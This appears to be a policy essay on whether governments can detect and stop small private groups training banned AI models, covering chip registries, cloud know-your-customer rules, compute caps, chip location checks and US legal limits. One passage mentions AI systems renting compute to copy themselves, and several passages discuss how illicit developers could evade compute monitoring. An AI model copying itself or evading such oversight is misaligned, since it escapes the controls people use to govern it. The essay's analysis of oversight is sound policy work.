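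$$n = f \cdot \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-m/N)}$$

chips a year, where *f* is the number of rounds of checks each year. Suppose the register lists 10 million chips and inspectors want a 90% chance of success. To catch a state that diverts 10,000 chips for a year, they need to check about 2,300. To catch a group that diverts 300 chips for 130 days, they need almost three rounds of 77,000, or about 215,000 checks a year. That is not an absurd number, since by Baker's rough estimates IAEA inspectors examine some 165,000 items and seals annually. But it is more than ninety times the effort, and it grows in proportion to the number of chips in the world.

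Diversion is easier to detect when many groups do it. If a hundred such groups each divert 300 chips, 30,000 are missing, and inspectors will probably need fewer than 800 checks to discover a gap. They would soon know which registered owners were missing chips. But they would still have to find a hundred hiding places, and the checks would not detect chips that were never registered.

Visits to groups that the authorities already know about would be cheap by comparison. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, and it carries out around 2,900 inspections a year, so each costs roughly $50,000. Three visits a year to 2,400 groups would cost about $370 million, far less than big technology companies spend on a single data centre. The cost per group, $150,000 a year, is high only relative to the group's own resources, such as a cluster worth $9 million. Most of the money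 would go into finding the groups, and the nuclear record includes no figure for that because the intelligence agencies paid for the search themselves.

Retaliation changes more fundamentally. States often keep agreements because each side can punish the other by abandoning its own restraint. In the simplest model of this, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cheating brings a one-off gain *G*, after which cooperation collapses and the cheater loses *L* every year. If the cheater values next year at a fraction δ of this year, restraint pays as long as

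$$G \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,L.$$

A state has a large *L*, because its rivals could resume their own programmes and its allies could drop it. A group of twenty people loses almost nothing when a foreign government resumes training, and may welcome it if the group wants more AI in the world. The group might also dissolve once the run is finished, which would make δ nearly zero. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that reciprocity could also fail between states, because a state might become too powerful to punish after a single successful violation. For private individuals, the threat of prison can replace reciprocity, and may frighten them more than sanctions frighten a president, but only where a court can reach them.

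Enforcers must also identify who committed a violation. Emery-Xu and colleagues count easy attribution among the advantages of a regime with few members, because a violation leaves only a few suspects. When a banned missile flew in Russia, it was obvious whose it was. Baker expects that a violation of his chip rules would be traceable to a particular facility, its owner and the host state. That seems right for registered data centres, but a forbidden model that appears on a file-sharing site could have come from any of 2,400 groups, or from a state trying to make it look as if one of them was responsible.

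### Why private groups may be easier to stop

There is a good case that all this exaggerates the difficulty. States have been the most successful cheats in arms control because they have sovereignty, armies and large budgets, and private groups have none of these. A state can turn inspectors away, and it can threaten to retaliate if foreigners threaten to bomb a site. It can also put a data centre inside a military base, supply it from its own power station and classify the project. A group of twenty people in a rented industrial unit has a landlord and an electricity bill that could expose it, and it cannot legally refuse a search warrant.

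States have a long history of cheating. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no verification system, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that South Africa built nuclear weapons undetected. They also found no clear example of major powers agreeing to stop developing a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. No private group has built a nuclear weapon, and the private traffickers who dealt in the equipment sold it to states.

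Companies are even more exposed. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that firms are vulnerable to domestic and international law "in a way states are not", and that even countries with little AI industry of their own have fined a company like Google billions of dollars. The researchers therefore think cooperation on AI could be more feasible than on nuclear weapons as long as firms lead the field, but they suspect this advantage may not last, because states that notice how far behind they are will want to catch up.

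If each of 24 states has a 1% chance per year of getting away with a violation and each of 2,400 private groups has a 0.01% chance, the formula gives a yearly risk of 21% for either population. A hundred times as many actors are no more dangerous together if each is a hundred times less likely to succeed. That ratio is believable where police are competent, but it is much smaller where there are no police, because a state's sovereignty indirectly protects groups that its government won't act against.

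Small groups also have fewer people who could betray them, which makes them harder to detect. If each member has a 2% chance of talking to the authorities, a group of twenty has a 33% chance of exposure, while a secret state programme with 2,000 staff is practically certain to leak. Whistleblowers and spies have been important in nuclear cases, but a tight circle of friends would offer fewer opportunities for either.

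The weakness of private groups matters less if the model itself is their weapon. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* warns that capabilities once limited to sophisticated militaries may now be within reach of small groups without expertise, or even individuals. It gives the example of an attacker running hundreds or thousands of AI agents in parallel to search for security holes. That work once took a large staff, but a small group with a capable model could do it without hiring anyone.

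### Who could govern, and at what stage

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort the possible forms of governance by who enforces the rules and at what stage of the technology they intervene.

| Stage | Professional bodies | States | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Research norms | Verified caps on technology | International verification |
| Proliferation | Publication norms | Non-proliferation regime | International monopoly |
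| Deployment | Voluntary standards | National standards | International regulation |

Professional norms have sometimes worked well. In 1975, biologists who had paused recombinant DNA research met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for it. But such rules depend on people caring about their professional standing. Professional norms did not prevent the birth of gene-edited babies, and they would not restrain a group that wants to stay anonymous.

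Emery-Xu and colleagues regard non-proliferation as the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies. It requires less of the great powers, who keep what they have, and it is easier to monitor, because tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than inspecting activity inside a country. It can also tolerate some failures, because the tenth state to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first did. That last advantage does not apply to groups that want to kill as many people as possible, because the tenth such group could do as much harm as the first.

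An international monopoly would put the most advanced AI under a single organisation. The American Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed this for nuclear energy in 1946, on the grounds that inspections alone could never make rival nations secure. In AI, the organisation might not have to threaten anyone, because it could get so far ahead that competitors would give up. In a footnote, however, Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that a monopoly would not suffice if even modest AI let rogue actors develop powerful biological weapons, which they consider likely. Some form of global verification would then be necessary as well. The organisation's lead would not deter these actors, because they would not need the most advanced AI to build a weapon.

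### Denial or resilience

If governments cannot keep dangerous AI from thousands of groups, they might do better to prepare for a world in which such groups have it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued for this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They object to policies meant to keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, and monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to get the same effect.

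Narayanan and Kapoor also think that denial makes society more fragile. With fewer developers, more products depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses. A society that relies on keeping a model secret has few other defences if somebody leaks it. They would put the effort into resilience, meaning the ability to prevent, absorb and recover from attacks, whoever makes them. Much of that work belongs outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster, but an email provider can filter out the fraud.

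Resilience lowers a different term in the formula, the chance *h* that a violation leads to a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes a year is then *N* × *p* × *h*. If better defences stop 99 out of 100 attacks that would otherwise succeed, 2,400 groups, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of a violation, produce a yearly risk of 2.4%, the same as two dozen would without those defences. The defender does not have to find any of the groups, and the same defences work against hostile states.

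Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, reached a similar position in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She observed that a new capability is at first so expensive that only a few leading developers have it, and that it spreads as the cost falls. She called the period before it spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wanted governments to use it to strengthen their defences.

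Trends in computing costs suggest that small groups would need one to four years to match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models with 10²⁴ FLOP of their own. But they can download open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months, so the buffer is months long for any capability that developers are willing to publish.

In computer security, that may be enough. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get equivalent ones, and they can distribute a repair over the internet in hours (although many owners of old equipment never install it). Defences against biological threats take longer. The first covid-19 vaccines were authorised almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was extraordinarily fast, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Emery-Xu and colleagues call a technology "destruction-dominant"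 if it can cause large-scale destruction that nobody can defend against. They think it is probably imperative to keep such a technology in few hands, especially if small groups could use it.

Defenders in biology have some options that do not involve AI. Anyone who designs a pathogen on a computer still has to make it, and an initiative called IBBIS is trying to get DNA manufacturers to screen their orders. But 94% of countries have no national oversight of research that could also be used to make weapons, according to an IBBIS statement that Emery-Xu and colleagues quote. Barnett and Scher's doubts about defensive technologies look strongest in biology.

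Imperfect denial is also useful when defences take time to build. Suppose policing cuts each of the 2,400 groups' chance of an undetected violation to a tenth, or 0.01% a year. Somebody will still succeed eventually, and over ten years the risk is back to 91%. But the average wait for the first violation rises from five months to about four years, and in four years a government could set up DNA screening and build vaccine factories. If it does neither, the policing only postpones the harm. The sceptics could still object that the policing restricts freedom and competition too much for a delay of this kind, and that it might weaken the open research that defenders need.

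People whose main fear is superintelligence have a different objection, that resilience works only if society survives the first attacks and learns from them. The extinction that Scher and colleagues fear would leave no one to adapt, so even one violation out of 2,400 would be unacceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor don't share that fear and expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people in control throughout. If they are right, thousands of unlicensed developers are roughly the same kind of problem as computer crime. But if Scher and colleagues are right, even a 2.4% yearly risk from two dozen well-behaved states is far too high, because it compounds to more than 50% over thirty years.

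## What can a willing and capable state do at home?

A group's chance of breaking the rules undetected depends on who or what might give it away, such as a chip seller's invoice or a member who has second thoughts. A state that controls its whole territory can create more of these leads and follow them up. The twenty people with 300 H100s would encounter the state's tools in roughly the order of their project's steps, starting with the purchase. Scher and colleagues have drafted the most detailed set of such rules, an agreement that leaves much of the domestic work to national authorities under an international technical body. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

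### Buying or renting the chips

Anyone who sells 300 H100s has a record of the sale, and a chip registry combines such records into a list of which chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Under the draft agreement, each government has 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, recording the location, type and number of the chips and their serial numbers where available. It must update the register at least every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction. Inspectors track new chips from the factory until a declared data centre installs them.

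Chips bought before the register existed are harder to find. Governments can order owners to report them, check distributors' sales and financial records, and interview technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy as well. They rate sites with 1,000 chips "unclear" and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The group of twenty, with 300 chips, falls between these last two sizes. Scher and colleagues would search for old chips even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's supply.

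Chip makers, dealers and owners of sizeable clusters do most of the paperwork for a registry. The draft spares small buyers by asking governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, because Scher and colleagues expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once the clusters are registered. This makes the registry weaker against small groups. A state could register every sale instead, but then each laboratory or small firm that buys a single server would have to report it.

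If the group rents its chips, a cloud company has the records. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require these companies to identify their largest customers, as banks already must. A customer would provide proof of incorporation, name its directors, identify its beneficial owners (anyone who controls the company or holds at least 25% of it) and explain in general terms what the computing is for. The provider would check these details against government registers, watch for changes in usage and report customers who match a high-risk profile, for instance because the source of their money is unclear. Egan and Heim also worry about AI systems that rent compute in order to copy themselves, which identity checks might expose.

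Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so without reading a customer's data they can work out how many operations the customer might have performed. Confirming what the operations were for is much harder, because training and inference can both use a great deal of compute, and some providers sell services designed to keep even the provider from seeing what a customer is running. The number of chips, how they are connected and the pattern of use give only indirect evidence of the purpose.

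Egan and Heim proposed an initial threshold equal to the compute used for GPT-4, so that the scheme would cover only a handful of models in 2023. The group of twenty would need seven years on 300 rented H100s to reach that threshold. It would reach the draft agreement's lower limit of 10²² FLOP in a little over a day, but any customer who spent about $18,500 at $2 per chip-hour would reach that limit too. Egan and Heim expect low compliance costs because their threshold affects few customers, and that argument fails at 10²² FLOP. For comparison, American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime.

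Banking also shows that a reporting duty achieves little until somebody enforces it. According to Egan and Heim, American banks largely ignored theirs from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Some customers then began splitting transactions to stay under the $10,000 threshold, and Congress made that a crime. Cloud companies would need to share information with each other to notice customers splitting computing work to stay under a threshold, and US antitrust law may restrict such sharing. They also have no record of a group that owns its own hardware.

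### Declaring the training run

The draft agreement also prohibits developers from conducting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some models near the state of the art in August 2025 had used (DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴). Scher and colleagues chose this limit because they do not expect models trained below it with 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improve. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

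A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them open-weight. Governments cannot feasibly stop people from using these open-weight models, but Scher and colleagues think they can prevent large modifications.

Training runs between 10²² FLOP and the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP need permission. The developer's government must submit all the training code, give the technical body's staff access to all the data, and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors must be in the building and approve the run in writing, and the code may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. It can grant exemptions, for example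 for self-driving cars or medical technology, and exempted runs may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is a lot of procedure for a run that may cost a university laboratory $18,500 in chip time. Scher and colleagues set the lower limit at 10²² because hobbyists would not cross it by accident and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. They still want to monitor runs just above it, partly so that the authorities notice if algorithms keep improving despite the restrictions.

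A legal duty to declare training runs makes an undeclared run an offence in itself, so police who discover one do not have to prove that the model was dangerous. The duty does not help police find a group that keeps quiet, whatever its size.

### Keeping chips where inspectors can see them

The draft agreement goes further and makes it an offence to possess a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Police only need to count chips to enforce this rule, which helps because they can rarely tell from outside what a computer is calculating.

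Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 because few individuals own that many, training at that scale probably poses little risk, and smaller clusters would be even harder to find. They accept that 16 is already challenging and that the technical body might have to lower the limit to 8.

The number also fits the training limits. By their calculation, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume low-precision arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and chips that run at half their rated speed. Under the slower assumptions behind the group's 130 days, 16 chips would take 24 days and 6.6 years respectively. The faster assumptions leave the police less time, because the twenty people would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days instead of 130.

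Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and admit inspectors, while a company with 50 chips might have to move them to a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. The US government could compel this by eminent domain if it paid compensation, though other constitutional objections would remain. Hospitals, banks and universities with more than 16 chips would have to comply.

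Once the chips are in a declared facility, inspectors can check how their owners use them. They can install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also limit the chips to slow network connections, which are sufficient for inference but not for training with 2025 methods. If none of this gives enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. The US government already inspects some private businesses continuously. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors on site.

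The facilities rule misses lawful clusters of 16 chips or fewer and, like every rule so far, groups that hide larger ones. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) examined how an enforcer could detect a training run spread across many small sites. Rahman, who works at the same institute as Scher, would add a memory limit to the definition of a cluster, so that any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would count. Rahman estimates that an illicit developer would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Each additional site requires purchases and staff, which gives the police another chance to discover the run. Ordinary research workstations would stay below the limit.

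Chips could eventually do some of the monitoring themselves. One proposal has a chip answer a coded challenge from a server at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the answer arrives after a time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server is at most

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where *c* is the speed of light. An answer within a thousandth of a second puts the chip within 150 kilometres. That may be enough to show that a chip is still in the country, but it does not identify an industrial unit. If many chips stopped answering at once, though, the authorities would know that something was wrong. A second proposal makes a chip stop working unless the authorities regularly renew its licence. In a third, chips can exchange data at high speed only within a group that the authorities have approved.

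Rahman notes that existing hardware lacks these mechanisms and that engineers can add them later only to chips with suitable firmware. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They think old chips could get secure monitoring within one to two years if the authorities already know where the chips are, and they expect mechanisms that can withstand a competent state to take another two to five years to develop. Neither would help against the 300 chips the group already has, because the authorities don't know where those are. Lawful owners would also have to trust whoever could switch off their chips remotely.

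### Tips, money and warrants

The remaining tools don't depend on the hardware. The draft agreement protects employees, contractors, suppliers and relatives who report a violation. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting, requires channels for confidential and anonymous reports, and obliges governments to offer asylum to informants and their families. Rahman also proposes paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it gives them 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty.

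If a reward raised each of the twenty members' chance of talking from 2% to 5%, the group's chance of exposure would rise from 33% to 64%. A group of five would still have only a 23% chance of exposure at the higher rate. Whistleblowing therefore works best against projects that need many people, and it may never expose a few friends who believe in what they are doing. It burdens almost nobody outside the project except people who are the subject of false or malicious reports.

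Banks already report suspicious transactions to the government, and investigators could look for illicit AI projects by comparing those reports with chip sales, rents and electricity bills. Rahman thinks that private buyers in a market economy could hardly conceal purchases on the scale of the largest projects, and estimates that an illicit model comparable to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would take about $441 million of hardware. The group of twenty spent $9 million. Companies routinely spend that much on machinery, so a bank has no reason to find the payment suspicious unless someone tells it what to look for. For projects below a few million dollars, financial records are probably useful mainly for confirming suspicions raised by other evidence.

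Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by how much they would burden people who do nothing wrong.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
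| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends the last four. None of them works better against states than against private groups, and the gap is widest for whistleblower programmes, because one government's law does little for insiders in another government's secret project. These ratings are judgements, and they assume a well-funded developer with many sites and employees. They probably overstate how well the tools would work against twenty people in one building.

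The authorities are also more likely to discover an illicit run the longer it lasts. Rahman allows for runs of up to two years. If the authorities have a 5% chance of discovering a project each month, they have a 71% chance of finding it within two years but only a 20% chance within the group's 130 days.

Any of these leads may end in a search. The police need enough evidence to persuade a judge, and the rules on possession make that easier, since a seller's record of 300 unregistered chips already suggests an offence. A search burdens the people at the address, even if their chips turn out to be held legally. It can expose a cluster of any size, but only after somebody has supplied the address. For a project with several sites, Rahman recommends coordinated inspections, because evidence from one site may lead to the others and closing one may not stop the work. The draft agreement's short-notice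 inspections need the consent of both the United States and China, so a local warrant will usually be faster.

### Restricting research

All these rules weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use the older estimate that efficiency triples each year, and conclude that the smallest cluster that authorities monitor would have to shrink at the same rate. The limit would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one in about two and a half years. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, as Ho now guesses, that would take little more than a year. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

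They also fear sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 in one step, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than deep learning might need far less hardware from the start.

The draft agreement therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or drastically cheaper to train. It also restricts research on how to train models outside monitored facilities, design faster or more efficient AI chips, and manufacture those chips better. A research division would classify this work as either controlled, meaning governments would monitor it, or banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

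To check whether people comply, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the best models. However, about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The state can use salaries as well as penalties. A programme founded in 1994 paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

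Monitoring the few hundred critical people would slow the largest developers. It would do less about outsiders. Scher and colleagues concede that pursuing an alternative approach might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Research rules could still help against a group like the twenty, who rely on other people's published methods, because their 300 chips would not become more useful every year if the ban held.

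### The law in December 2026

Existing laws are much looser, and most use training compute to decide which models they cover. According to Rahman, the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, which has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risks and sets penalties of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach.

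China's 2023 rules for generative AI have no compute threshold and apply to services offered to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, which would include a secret project.

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A 2023 executive order, which lapsed in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The group of twenty would have reached the lower threshold in 13 days.

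Two bills introduced in July 2026 would bring back federal duties for large developers. The FRONTIER Act covers only those who train models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). One of its sponsors told Ripon Advance that it focuses on a "handful of companies" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut down their most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the operator offers the system to others, the system must also have earned at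 least $500 million in the previous year, which a hidden group's system would be unlikely to do.

The table shows how long 300 H100s running at 30% of their rated speed would take to reach each rule's compute threshold, and what that would cost at $2 per chip-hour.

| Rule | Status | Compute trigger | Time for 300 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.5 years |
| California SB 53 | Law | 10²⁶ FLOP | 36 years |
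| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 10²⁶ operations | 36 years |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | $100 million of computing | 19 years |
| Draft agreement, permission | Proposal | 10²² FLOP | About a day |
| Draft agreement, ban | Proposal | 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 days |

American states that want to do more have met resistance from Washington. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In Utah, a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations died in the state senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may move faster than Congress after Democratic victories in the November elections. Even then, a new state law on the Californian model would miss small developers.

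Federal chip policy comes closer to a search for hidden hardware, but it is aimed at chips abroad. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which had not passed as of early December. The act would require a way to track advanced AI chips sent abroad. The March version, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, covers chips that are exported or moved within a foreign country, so it would not cover a sale from one American company to another.

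The same is true of cloud computing. In November the Commerce Department took what Eastland calls a first step towards keeping Chinese firms off clusters that could train advanced models. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate the computing power that Chinese firms rent overseas, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The proposed rewards for informants, which the Senate has passed, are also for reports of illegal chip exports. If the twenty people were Americans working in Ohio, they could buy 300 H100s, train a model past 10²⁴ FLOP and publish it without breaking any of these rules, and the police would have no grounds for a warrant.

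## What does domestic policing cost in civil liberties?

Congress could give the police grounds to search the twenty people in Ohio by making their cluster or training run an offence. But constitutions partly protect a person's freedom to publish a model, rent a computer or keep machines in a locked room. American courts protect publication most and ordinary business records least, and in both cases much depends on how many people a rule affects.

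### Publishing methods and models

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to publish or teach banned research. In the United States, this would restrict speech based on its content, which courts allow only if the government has a compelling reason and no narrower way to achieve its aim. An order that stops a publication before it appears, known as a prior restraint, is even harder to justify. In 1971, the Nixon administration failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

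The closest precedent for AI is a 1979 case about the hydrogen bomb. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how the bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats practically all information about nuclear weapon design as restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, ordered the magazine not to publish because he thought that wrongly ruling in its favour could contribute to a nuclear war.

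The order lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. An appeals court then dismissed it without deciding whether the "born secret" doctrine is constitutional, and no higher court has decided since. A government that wanted to make AI training methods secret could cite Warren's order, but that order is one district judge's ruling about a weapon whose danger nobody disputed. A method that makes training cheaper is useful for medical models as well as dangerous ones, so a judge would have more reason to doubt a ban on publishing it.

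Computer code also has some protection, though American courts disagree about how much. The first important cases were about encryption software, which the government regulated much like weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a professor, needed a licence to publish his encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that his source code (the version of a program that people write and read) was expression, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas and check each other's work. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a second appeals court protected all source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read.

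This protection has limits. The *Junger* court left a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, which a rule passes if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. In 2001 a third appeals court applied this test and upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

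The most recent ruling is narrower still. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents the files for 3D-printing a gun, and Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, sued. Judge Krause held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that anyone who claims First Amendment protection for code must show that the particular use of it communicates ideas, and that purely functional code has no protection. Krause borrowed a legal scholar's example that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. The company lost because it had not explained what its files expressed, so the court never decided whether gun files can be speech. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), protection will now depend on how "expressive"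 judges find the code. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement among the appeals courts.

Under Krause's test, a developer who posts a model's parameters so that anyone can run it probably has a weak free-speech claim. The file is a long list of numbers that nobody can read as text, and its main use is to make a computer do something. A research group that posts the same file with a paper, so that others can study why the model behaves as it does, has a better claim. Judges would have to look at the purpose of each upload, and a group that wanted to spread a dangerous model could easily add a paper. If a court treated the file as speech, it could still uphold a ban on one model that the government had shown to be dangerous. A ban on every model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be much harder to defend, since many of them are harmless.

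A limit on training is easier to defend in court than a limit on publishing, because it restricts what people do with machines, not what they say. Scher and colleagues consider a restriction on research necessary, but it is probably the part of their agreement that American courts would be most likely to strike down.

### Records and searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police conduct a search, in the legal sense, when they intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy. They generally need a warrant to do this, and a judge may issue one only if there is probable cause and the police describe exactly what they want to search.

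For decades, Americans had no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they had given to a company. The Supreme Court applied this third-party doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to apply the doctrine to a week of mobile phone location records, because these reveal so much about a person's life and nobody really chooses to share them. It extended *Carpenter* in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), holding that access to even two hours of location data is a search. Police looking for a bank robber had used a warrant to obtain Google's records of the phones near the scene, and the Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The justices compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

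These cases suggest that a cloud company's records fall into two groups. The customer's name, the number of chips rented and the hours of use resemble bank records. The company needs them for billing, and they reveal little about anyone's private life. The customer's code, training data and finished model resemble the documents in *Chatrie*. A duty to report customers above a threshold is therefore probably lawful without a warrant, while a duty to scan every customer's work for signs of forbidden training probably is not. Detailed logs of power use and network traffic are harder to classify, because an expert might infer from them what the customer is computing.

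The future of the third-party doctrine is uncertain. TeachPrivacy, a legal blog, describes its "slow death". But Pennsylvania's highest court has held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. The lawyer William Fallon takes this ruling as a sign that some courts still apply the doctrine aggressively.

The size of the threshold also matters in law. In 1974 the US Supreme Court upheld the rule that makes banks report cash transactions above $10,000. Two justices in the majority warned that requiring reports on much smaller sums would raise difficult constitutional questions, because a person's spending can reveal beliefs and associations. The same argument would apply to cloud computing. A reporting threshold of $100 million in spending on chips would cover large companies, but one of $18,500 would also cover many individual researchers.

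A group that owns its chips has no cloud records, so the police would have to look at the building. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that pointing a heat sensor at a house is a search. The officers in that case were looking for marijuana grow lamps, but a hidden cluster also gives off a great deal of heat. Sixteen H100s draw about 21 kilowatts, roughly seventeen times as much as an average American home, and electricity records would reveal that too. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city searches its residents' homes when it reads their meters every 15 minutes. The court allowed the readings because the city collected them to run the grid, but suggested that it might rule differently if the police used them. Industrial buildings have less protection than homes, so the twenty people in a rented unit would have a weaker case than somebody with a cluster in the basement.

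Inspectors can enter some closely regulated businesses without a warrant. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), the state must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and the inspections must be necessary to make the rules work. The law must also tell owners to expect inspections and limit when, where and what inspectors may search. In 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years (alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels. Large AI data centres might qualify if Congress passed detailed rules and showed that they were dangerous, but a hospital with 20 chips would have good reason to object to warrantless inspections.

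For most other businesses, inspectors need at least an administrative warrant. This is easier to get than a criminal warrant, because a judge can approve a programme of routine inspections without evidence against any particular owner. Random checks of registered clusters could work this way, but they would not help against the group in Ohio, because its address is not on the register.

Registration can also force people to incriminate themselves. In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not convict a man for failing to register an illegal gun, because registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. Congress then barred prosecutors from using the registration as evidence, and the Court accepted the new version of the law. A chip register would probably need a similar rule, so that owners of forbidden clusters could come forward without fear that their registration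 would be used against them. The rule would be needed at least for individuals, since companies have no right to refuse to incriminate themselves.

### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

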